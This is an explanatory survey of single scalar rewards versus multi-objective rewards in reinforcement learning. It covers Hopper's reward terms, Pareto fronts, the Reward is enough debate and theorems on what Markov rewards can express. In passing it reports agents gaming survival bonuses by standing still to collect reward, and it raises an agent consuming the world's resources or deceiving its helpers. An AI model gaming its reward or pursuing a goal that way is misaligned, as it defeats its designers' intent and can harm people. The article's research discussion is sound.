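# One reward or many: single scalar rewards and multi-objective fitness in training capable agents

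## What does it mean to train an agent on one score or on several?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. The agent may steer a robot, play a game or write text. After each action or each attempt it receives a number, the reward, and training changes it so that it collects more reward in future. Designers usually care about several things, such as speed, safety and cost. Because the standard method accepts only one number, they combine those concerns before training starts. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is instead a list of numbers, one for each concern, and the trade-off between them becomes an explicit part of the problem. Researchers disagree about whether the choice between one number and a list limits what an agent can become.

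### How a score shapes an agent

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard model as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The sum of the rewards over an attempt, often with later ones counted for less, is the return. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which for an agent that starts in state $s_0$ is

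$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. Each policy has one expected return, so for any two policies, either one is better or they tie, which is not guaranteed with a list of rewards.

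Evolutionary search instead keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores each copy with a fitness function and keeps the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied one such system, Google's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. Its candidates are computer programs. A large language model (a neural network trained on text) rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, a fixed piece of code runs and scores each new version, and the higher scorers become the parents of the next generation. Each candidate is scored once, rather than after every action, but the score is used for ranking, just as the return is.

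### Single rewards that are really sums

A single score often combines several goals. Georgiev and colleagues introduce their method with the task of building a network on 50 points that has as many links as possible and no closed loops of three or four links. The natural score is the number of links minus a penalty for forbidden loops. To reduce both goals to one number, someone has to choose how heavily forbidden loops count relative to links.

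The Hopper task, a common test in robot learning, shows this in more detail. A simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward by applying torque at three joints. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version, gives a reward with three terms. With the default weights, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

The 1 is a bonus for not having fallen, $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and $\lVert a_t\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared torques, each of which lies between −1 and 1. An attempt ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds of simulated time).

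The weights set priorities among the objectives. Full torque at all three joints subtracts 0.003 points per step, or 3 points over a complete attempt, while staying upright for the whole attempt adds 1,000. Saving effort is one of the objectives, but with these weights it can do little more than decide between behaviors that otherwise score about the same.

Once the terms are added, nobody can recover them from the total. A return of about 1,000 could come from a robot that stood still for the full 1,000 steps or from one that hopped at one metre per second and fell over halfway through. The software records the terms separately for diagnostics, but a standard learning algorithm trains only on the sum.

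This ambiguity has caused problems in practice. In the experiments of *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), survival bonuses in Hopper and similar tasks led the search to policies that kept the robots standing still for a thousand steps. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training to avoid this. In the related Humanoid task, the bonus is 5 per step, so a motionless robot collects nearly 5,000 points. Some earlier work counted 2,500 points as success in that task, a threshold a robot can pass by standing still.

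Hidden sums can be much longer than Hopper's. *SP-HLM* (2026) lists 14 reward terms for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects: eight for tracking a reference motion, five penalties, and a bonus for time with the foot in the air. The penalty for exceeding a joint's limits has a weight of −10, a hundred times that of the penalty for an undesired contact. Hidden sums also appear in the training of language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the rule-based reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason about mathematics and code, is the sum of an accuracy score and a score for correct formatting, weighted equally.

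The weights in such sums rarely come from a theory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from the researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the car behaved acceptably.

### Keeping the objectives apart

The alternative is to give the training algorithm a vector reward, which is a list of numbers, one for each objective, instead of their sum. The expected return is then also a list. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions, which a small example based on Hopper can illustrate. Suppose that only forward movement and staying upright matter, and that four policies are available. The figures are invented, but they use Hopper's scoring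 and leave out its tiny penalty for effort.

| Policy | Behaviour | Forward points | Upright points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Stands still for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Creep | 0.5 m/s for 900 steps, then falls | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Sprint | 2 m/s for 500 steps, then falls | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Stumble | 1 m/s for 500 steps, then falls | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Sprint dominates Stumble, since it stays up just as long and goes twice as far. No policy dominates Stand, Creep or Sprint, because each beats every other policy on at least one objective. Their outcomes make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no available option dominates. Stand and Stumble have the same sum, but Stand is a defensible choice for someone who cares a great deal about not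 falling, whereas Sprint is better than Stumble for anyone who values both objectives.

Dominance rules out the bad options but doesn't choose among the remaining three. That takes a utility function, a rule for rating a combination of scores overall. Using one to turn several objectives into a single number is called scalarisation, and the weighted sum is its simplest form. Suppose a forward point counts 1 and an upright point counts $w$. Sprint has the highest total when $w$ is below 1.375, Creep when $w$ is between 1.375 and 4.5, and Stand when $w$ is above 4.5. Moving $w$ from 1.3 to 1.4 therefore replaces a robot that sprints and crashes with one that creeps along for most of the attempt. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sensitivity as a general weakness of weighted rewards. Every policy on the front in this example wins under some weight,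 but on some other fronts there are policies that a weighted sum never selects, whatever the weights.

A utility function need not be a weighted sum. "As far as possible, provided it stays up for 800 steps" is also a clear preference, and it selects Creep. Such a rule can give different results depending on whether it is applied to the average outcome or to each attempt. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who is usually early and sometimes late. An employer with flexible hours will judge the commuter's average, but one that fines every late arrival will judge each day.

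A vector reward can still hide information. Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper* is a version of the same robot task that returns three numbers, for forward movement, height and control cost. Their sum with weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 is the ordinary Hopper reward. The survival bonus has no component of its own, so it must already be included in the others. Mone and colleagues built a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it, with treasures on both sides of the map. Policies at neighbouring points on the Pareto front can send the submarine in opposite directions. If the waters on one side are dangerous and no objective covers danger, the two policies have almost the same scores even though one is more dangerous.

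### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about single and multiple rewards tend to run together several questions whose answers do not depend on each other.

A reward expresses the behaviour that ranks highest under it, however hard that behaviour may be to find. If the wanted behaviour does not rank highest, more training will not help. What a reward can express depends on more than its number of components. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep. A single moment of play may not show whether it has done so, so the designers of one system scored a run of recent video frames. They needed a reward that depends on history, but it could still be a single number.

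Two rewards can favour the same policy and still differ greatly in how much the agent learns from each attempt. If the only reward is a 1 at the goal, the agent learns nothing about where the goal lies until it reaches it by chance. A reward for progress is also a single number, but the agent can learn from it along the way. Separate reward components add information about why the agent chose an action. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase. If its owner asks why it did not swerve, a robot trained on one number can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate values, the owner could learn that swerving would have almost removed the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then ask whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or had the wrong priorities.

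An evaluator can measure several things while the optimiser selects for only one. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), an evolutionary search for methods of analysing maps, the evaluator returns five metrics for each candidate, but only one, a measure of how well two groupings agree, decides which candidates survive. The other four are just logged, though someone reading the code quickly could mistake this for a multi-objective system. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) describes a more direct test of how a search uses its scores, with an AlphaEvolve-style search on problems from five domains. Hiding the numerical scores from the language model that writes new programs made little difference, as long as the model still saw the best earlier programs. When it saw randomly chosen programs with their scores attached, performance collapsed. The scores helped mainly by determining which programs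 the model saw. This result applies to one kind of search, and an algorithm that computes its updates directly from reward values may behave quite differently.

How capable an agent must be to earn a reward depends on its environment. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal is easy to earn in a corridor with three positions and an exit at each end, which Murphy uses as a textbook exercise. To earn the same reward in a video game that generates a new level for every attempt, an agent must cope with places it has never seen. An experiment that changes both the reward and the environment therefore cannot show which of them caused a difference in ability.

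### When the objectives are combined, and by whom

Any training process that ends with one policy involves a choice about how to trade off the objectives. The designers can make that choice before training by fixing the weights, or someone can make it afterwards by picking a point on a Pareto front. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about when the objectives should be combined and who should do it.

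Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers who write a single reward are guessing both what other people want and what behaviour a given set of weights will produce. In their reservoir example, farmers need water in the irrigation season, people on the shore fear floods, and a power station earns money from releases. Doubling the weight on electricity may not double the amount generated. They would prefer the system to compute a range of good policies and let a local council or government choose. Storing these policies also saves retraining if preferences change, as when a new government revises its plans for buying military equipment. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) adds that an agent with a vector reward can pursue its present goal while learning about goals it may have in future, which is hard to do from a single total.

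Their best concrete evidence comes from two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one reward that covered both aims implicitly, and it got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of its policies were better than the first study's. The evidence is modest, since an engineer might have found the same policies by trying more weights, but the first team had no way of knowing that better policies existed.

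Combining the objectives into one score at the start also has advantages. Finding a set of policies takes a lot of computation, as Mone and colleagues acknowledge, and sometimes the exchange rate between objectives is already known. When the objectives are quantities of goods sold on an open market, for example, their prices can be used as the weights. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, offers both a weighted sum and a list of named scores that the search optimises jointly, and recommends starting with the sum. A companion page, Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, gives as the reason that combined scores are easier to reason about and debug.

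The weights can also come from someone who isn't an engineer. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from a task described in ordinary language, work out its basic objectives, choose measurable terms for them, and then set the weights by asking a person which outcomes they prefer. The result is still a linear reward, completed before training begins.

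## Why do some researchers think a single reward is enough?

The case for a single reward combines two claims. The first is that one number can represent anything a person might want an agent to do. The second is that, in a sufficiently complex world, an agent has to become intelligent to maximize almost any such number well. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has defended both.

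### Two hypotheses about reward

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If that is right, the standard model of reinforcement learning can represent any goal. Other researchers are more cautious. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, although two of the three researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has long specialised in reinforcement learning.

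The claim about abilities comes from *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). All four authors, including Sutton, worked at DeepMind at the time. They propose that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, abilities arise as by-products of maximising a reward that isn't given specifically for those abilities. This is a bolder claim than the unsurprising one that an agent would learn to identify objects if it earned a point for each correct identification.

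The reward hypothesis and the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* don't imply each other. Even if some goals can't be written as one number, a simple reward for food could still produce an agent with memory, language and foresight. Several objections to *Reward is enough* are really objections to the reward hypothesis.

### Squirrels and pebbles

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that has to avoid hunger. It needs perception to recognise good nuts, motor control to handle them, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence, since other animals steal, and a squirrel that bluffs about its hiding places should lose fewer nuts. All of these abilities serve one goal, and none needs a separate reward.

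Their second example uses a deliberately trivial reward, one point for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may have to tell round pebbles from others, travel to beaches, understand how tides move stones and persuade people to help. Eventually it might quarry and shape its own pebbles, or build a corporation to collect them. Since collecting food and collecting pebbles require many of the same abilities, Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much for whether intelligence emerges.

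This argument depends mostly on how varied the agent's world is, since an agent shut in a room with a box of pebbles would need almost none of these abilities. Experiments are needed to determine whether more varied training worlds produce more capable agents.

A learning agent may also fall short of the best possible pebble collector. Picking up stones by hand already brings in a steady supply of pebbles, while most of the early steps towards founding a company bring in none, so an agent that learns by trial and error may never take them. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learning agents in complex worlds will become intelligent in practice, but they give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

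Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero received no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned these skills as parts of one way of playing, and discovered new opening sequences. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills in chess. So a single, infrequent reward can produce several abilities that work together, at least in a game where everyone agrees what counts as winning.

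### The reply, ability by ability

Outside board games, the objective is rarely so clear. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply by Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors, starts from this point and examines which of the abilities discussed by Silver and colleagues need more than one reward. Vamplew and his co-authors conclude that one reward is enough for knowledge and learning, and for imitation, though several might make learning more efficient.

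A single reward can handle the trade-off in perception between the resources used to gather information and the harm of misperceiving something. Vamplew and his co-authors point out that this trade-off need not be linear and may change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a squirrel can expect to eat 10,000 more nuts in its life, and that each look round for predators takes up time in which it could have eaten a tenth of a nut. Looking is worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk of death by more than 1 in 100,000. For an old squirrel with only 1,000 nuts ahead of it, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The trade-off between eating and safety has changed by a factor of ten, although food is still the only reward.

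The argument about social intelligence is partly mathematical. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. One always exists in standard games with a single payoff per player, but may not exist when each player's payoff is a list. Games with several objectives are therefore a different and less tractable problem, but this doesn't show that an agent with one reward can't learn to deal with others. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the agent's environment rather than relying on equilibria, which also lets the agent exploit the others' mistakes.

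Vamplew and his co-authors add that a competitor has to weigh its main goal against the effect of its actions on its opponents' later choices. But those choices affect the agent's own later rewards, so its return already accounts for them. Cooperating partners with different needs have to find a compromise, but each partner could still have just one reward.

Critics of this view accept that a single reward can give rise to language, and experiments have shown reward-maximising agents developing their own linguistic structures. But they doubt that a single reward can produce the full range of human language. A speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing that person's trust, and the critics think an agent with several objectives is far more likely to develop such sophistication. However, one long-term reward can cover both aims. A pebble-collecting agent that will need the same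 helpers next month has a reason not to deceive them now. Whether an agent would learn this more easily with a separate reward for trust is an open question, and a more promising line of argument for the critics.

The best argument from Vamplew and his co-authors is about generalisation. Silver and colleagues use the term to mean coping with new situations under the same reward, as when a fruit-eating animal comes to an unfamiliar tree. Vamplew's group is also concerned with new goals. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles is suddenly rewarded for shells instead, what it knows about tides will still be useful, but it won't have learned which actions lead to shells. An agent that had been receiving separate rewards for pebbles and shells could switch almost at once. But this only works if someone included a reward for shells beforehand. An agent with rewards for pebbles and driftwood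 would be no better prepared than one rewarded only for pebbles.

On general intelligence, the critics' reply is mostly about safety, since an agent that used the world's resources to collect pebbles would be alarming. This is a reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't suggest the agent would lack ability.

### Is a list of rewards the more general case?

Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a specialised problem, and argue that it is better to solve the general one, learning from a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. A method that works for lists of any length also works for a single reward, but a method built for a single reward cannot handle a longer list.

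A list of rewards is by definition more general than a single reward, but by a smaller margin than comparisons with weighted sums suggest. Critics of single rewards stress the compromises that weighted sums miss, but a single reward need not be a weighted sum. Suppose a hopping robot should travel as far as possible on each attempt, provided it stays up for 800 steps. A designer can give the robot no reward until the attempt ends, and then a reward equal to the distance covered if it stayed up long enough and zero if it didn't. The robot must be able to observe how far it has come and how long it has been up, but its reward is one number. Some preferences can't be expressed this way, including strict priority rankings, in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one.

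An agent with one reward also receives other information. In the model that Silver and colleagues use, the reward is one special observation among many. A hopping robot can sense its height and speed even if its reward is only a total. A vector reward singles out certain quantities as worth pursuing, so the algorithm learns which actions increase each of them. This guidance is useful, but an agent might also work it out for itself.

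### Objectives that an agent builds for itself

Vamplew and his co-authors consider whether an agent with a single external reward could create other rewards for itself, and take evolution as their example. Selection for reproductive success has produced animals with taste receptors for particular nutrients, so eating the right food is rewarding immediately, long before it contributes to any offspring. An artificial agent might likewise identify events that tend to come before its external reward and give itself a smaller reward for each. It would then get feedback sooner and more often.

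Silver and colleagues also note that the reward inside an agent can differ from its designers' goal as long as it serves that goal. Many algorithms already do something similar with a value function, a learned estimate of future return. In Go, for example, a move that raises the estimated chance of winning gives the agent useful feedback long before the game ends.

Both sides can therefore cite animals as an example, because a single outer measure, reproductive success, has shaped animals that appear to have many separate drives. They disagree about who should build the inner objectives. Vamplew and his co-authors object that an agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop them, and consider it more practical for engineers to design them. They also expect that engineers will usually find it easier to list several objectives than to find one number that covers them all.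 These arguments are about engineering effort, so they don't refute the hypothesis as a claim about what is possible. But if capable agents need many inner objectives, a single outer reward is enough only when there is time for a long search, like the many generations that evolution took.

### Could an experiment refute the hypothesis?

Herbert Roitblat's more basic complaint, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, is that the hypothesis is circular and so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the character in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. In a 2021 interview, AIhub's *What is AI?*, Sutton came close to accepting Roitblat's description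 when he said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

The charge is fair for the word "intelligence" but not for particular abilities. Researchers can define memory or language without mentioning reward, so whether a reward for collecting pebbles would produce either of them in a given world is a factual question. A success would support Silver and colleagues, but a failure would prove very little. They allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet and set no standard for how complex a world must be, so they could attribute any failure to a weak algorithm or an environment that was too simple. A proper test would have to fix the algorithm, the world and the amount of training in advance, and *Reward is enough* proposes no such test.

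Roitblat also argues that rewards only select among behaviours that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a way of representing the board and a method for searching through possible moves, and he credits much of its success to these. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the whole hypothesis, even for learning and imitation, where Vamplew and his co-authors accept it.

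Sutton replied in the AIhub interview that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On this reading, the reward defines the task and pushes the agent to build whatever the task requires, such as a model of the world, but it doesn't explain how the agent builds it. This answers Roitblat's point about AlphaZero, because an algorithm can contain a lot of human design and still be trained on a single reward. It also makes the hypothesis less useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether an agent will learn from a reward in the time available.

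### Many signals, one reward

Four years later, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) returned to the question of where rewards should come from. Developers often train language models on human ratings. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant cannot learn to give advice that is better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. Human feedback can also be grounded, for example when a person rates a cake after eating it.

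They still think that a single signal of this kind, pursued very effectively, may be sufficient to produce broad ability. They go on to say that it does not, on the face of it, give people a general-purpose system that they can steer. Their suggested remedy is a separate neural network that computes the reward, which can be written as

$$r_t=f_\theta(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is measurements from the environment, $u_t$ is the agent's exchanges with its user, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Training then runs at two levels. The agent maximises $r_t$, while feedback from the user adjusts $\theta$ to bring the reward closer to what the user wants.

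Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies based on learning from experience. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, which Fortune (2026) describes as committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing as investors, say that the company's system will learn entirely from the consequences of its own actions, without imitating people. Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, as Nichols (2026) reported in July in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning throughout its life. This is close to the premise of the squirrel argument. These statements are about where an agent's knowledge should come from and don't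 address whether a single reward is enough.

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. For a general agent, he suggested a single reward that covers at least three concerns: avoiding pain, gaining pleasure and coming to understand the environment better.

In their 2025 proposal, Silver and Sutton concede that people who want a useful assistant will need many measurements and a way to change how much each one counts, which is much the same as what Vamplew and his co-authors had asked for. This concession is about steering an agent. Silver and Sutton have not withdrawn the 2021 hypothesis, which was about what abilities an agent can acquire. The agent in their proposal still receives a single number, and they suggest that one could regard the user's feedback as the overall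 reward, with $f_\theta$ as an internal reward that the system builds to serve it.

Silver and Sutton keep a single reward, so they still have to deal with changing goals. When the user moves on from fitness to Spanish, the agent's estimates of future reward are out of date because it learned them under the old $f_\theta$. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, such as how a recommendation will affect a user's sleep or heart rate. With good predictions, an agent could work out which plans score well under a new reward without starting again. It would then be forecasting each thing its user might care about separately, which is much of what a multi-objective agent does.

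## Which goals can a single reward not express?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that one number can represent any goal. Researchers have since identified specific exceptions. A single reward can make almost any one policy, or way of behaving, score highest, but it often cannot rank all the other policies in the order a designer wants. That order matters because training in a complicated world usually produces one of those other policies rather than the best one.

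### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Chance affects what happens, so the preferences also have to cover gambles between histories. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all these gambles as the designer does. Bowling and colleagues take four conditions, or axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and add a fifth about time:

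1. Completeness: for any two options, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
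4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that experience. The experience can shrink the difference or remove it, but never reverse it.

Their theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest observation and action. A Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The value of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

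$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is the factor from the fifth axiom. This is the ordinary return, written one step at a time, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

The first four axioms are enough to guarantee a single reward of a more complicated kind. If $u(h)$ is the value of the history so far, the reward for the next step can be the amount by which that step changes it:

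$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

This reward is still one number, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. A single reward with enough memory can therefore express a goal that breaks only the fifth axiom. If a goal breaks any of the first four, no single reward can reproduce its ranking, however much the agent remembers.

### A limit that reverses a preference

Many practical goals involve maximizing one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break independence. Their example uses a small abstract environment, but a goal for a solar-powered delivery robot can break independence in the same way.

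| Plan for the day | Deliveries | Change in battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| Short round | 1 | +0.5 |
| Long round | 10 | −1 |
| Recharge | 0 | +1 |

The owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the battery does not lose charge on average. The owner prefers the short round to the long one because the long one breaks this limit. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot recharges or goes out. If it makes short rounds when it goes out, it averages 0.5 deliveries and gains 0.75 units of charge. If it makes long rounds, it averages 5 deliveries and breaks even on charge. Both plans respect the limit, so the owner now prefers the long round.

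Mixing in the same third option has reversed the preference. A single reward can't produce this reversal, because the recharging days add the same amount to both plans.

### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from the other end, with a designer who already has several rewards, $R_1$ to $R_k$. Each policy has an expected return on each of them, and the designer has some rule for ranking policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

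$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

A designer who has shown that no weighted sum works can therefore stop looking for a cleverer Markov reward.

This is because a policy's expected return is a sum, over every state and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. Every expected return is therefore a linear function of these frequencies. If the designer's ranking depends on the frequencies only through the $k$ original returns, the only linear functions available are weighted sums of those returns. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about social welfare in 1955. Under his assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

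This rules out several rules that people often want:

- Strict priority of one objective over another.
- Judging a policy by its worst score on any objective.
- Counting how many objectives reach their thresholds.
- Maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another, as the robot's owner wanted to do.

The exceptions are cases in which the rule is trivial. For example, if one objective always has the lowest score, judging by the worst score is the same as using that objective alone.

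Skalse and Abate's theorem is about rules for ranking policies by their average returns. The hopping robot, which is rewarded for distance only if it stays up for 800 steps, is not a counterexample. Its reward is a single number that includes a threshold, but the threshold applies to each attempt separately rather than to the average return.

### The utility of an average and the average utility

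Suppose an agent divides water between two farms, and each option gives one score per farm. Option A scores (10, 0), option B scores (0, 10) and option C scores (4, 4). No sensible weighting of the two scores selects C. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 2, C always totals 8, while the better of A and B totals at least 10.

Suppose instead that the agent's utility is the lower of the two scores, because the owner of the worse-off farm matters most. C now beats both A and B. But the agent could also flip a coin between A and B every season, which gives each farm an average of 5.

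| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip is the best policy if the utility function applies to the averages, and no better than A or B if it applies to each season, because one farm always gets nothing. Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected return (SER) and the second expected scalarised return (ESR). With $\mathbf{G}$ for the list of returns from one attempt and $u$ for the utility function, they are

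$$\text{SER}=u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

They always agree if $u$ is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an earlier example of disagreement, in which utility is the product of two scores. One policy in the example has the higher average on both scores, but their product is zero in every episode.

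The right criterion depends on the circumstances, as it does for the commuter whose employer judges either the average or each day. Farmers might accept the coin flip if they can store grain from good years, but would refuse it if one dry season would bankrupt them.

A single reward can express the ESR preference by giving the agent the lower of the two scores at the end of each season, but it cannot express the SER preference, which ranks a coin flip between A and B above either one. Under any single reward, the coin flip is worth the average of A and B, so it can't be better than both. Giving the agent a memory doesn't change this, because the preference violates the independence axiom.

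Some problems need more than one criterion at once. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, consider a company that assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years each cause a different kind of harm. The immediate harm from a large daily dose fits an ordinary single reward, because the company can calculate it from that day's doses. Calculating the monthly harm also requires a record of each worker's total so far. Long-term harm, if it depends non-linearly on the average dose, is a scalarised expected returns (SER) goal. In their simplified example, different criteria led to different work schedules, and they argue that existing methods don't optimise for all the timescales together.

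### One good policy or a whole ranking

These limits concern rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate point out that few limits remain if a goal just means one desired policy. For example, any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state is optimal if the agent gets a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other.

This has limited practical use. The designer would have to know the right action in every state, which would leave little to learn. The reward also treats all mistakes alike, so a self-driving car would lose one point for signalling late and one for running a red light. If training stopped short of the perfect policy, the reward would not make the less dangerous mistake more likely. Skalse and Abate use rankings for this reason.

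Some goals cannot be expressed by a single Markov reward, even if the reward only has to identify the best policies. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, always playing rock must be optimal too.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study cases where a designer would accept any of several policies. For example, the designer may want an agent on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If a reward makes "always up" and "always left" both optimal, then up and left must both be best moves in every square the agent can reach under either policy. A policy that alternates between them can then be just as good, so the reward can't favor only the policies that keep to one direction.

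To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets per setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, and less common when those policies only had to beat the rest and did not also have to tie with each other. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

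In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that a list of rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot, if the designer also sets a minimum for each return. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button. It should press red in one room and green in the other, but the designer doesn't mind which room gets which color. A single Markov reward cannot express this goal, for the same reason as in the grid example. In Miura's solution, pressing red earns (0, 0) and pressing green earns (1, −1), with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8.

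| Policy | Approximate returns | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red in both rooms | (0, 0) | No |
| Green in one room | (5, −5) | Yes |
| Green in both rooms | (10, −10) | No |

The second reward is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. The extra expressive power comes from the two limits, which together require the agent to press green neither too rarely nor too often. An agent that chose buttons at random would also earn about (5, −5) and pass.

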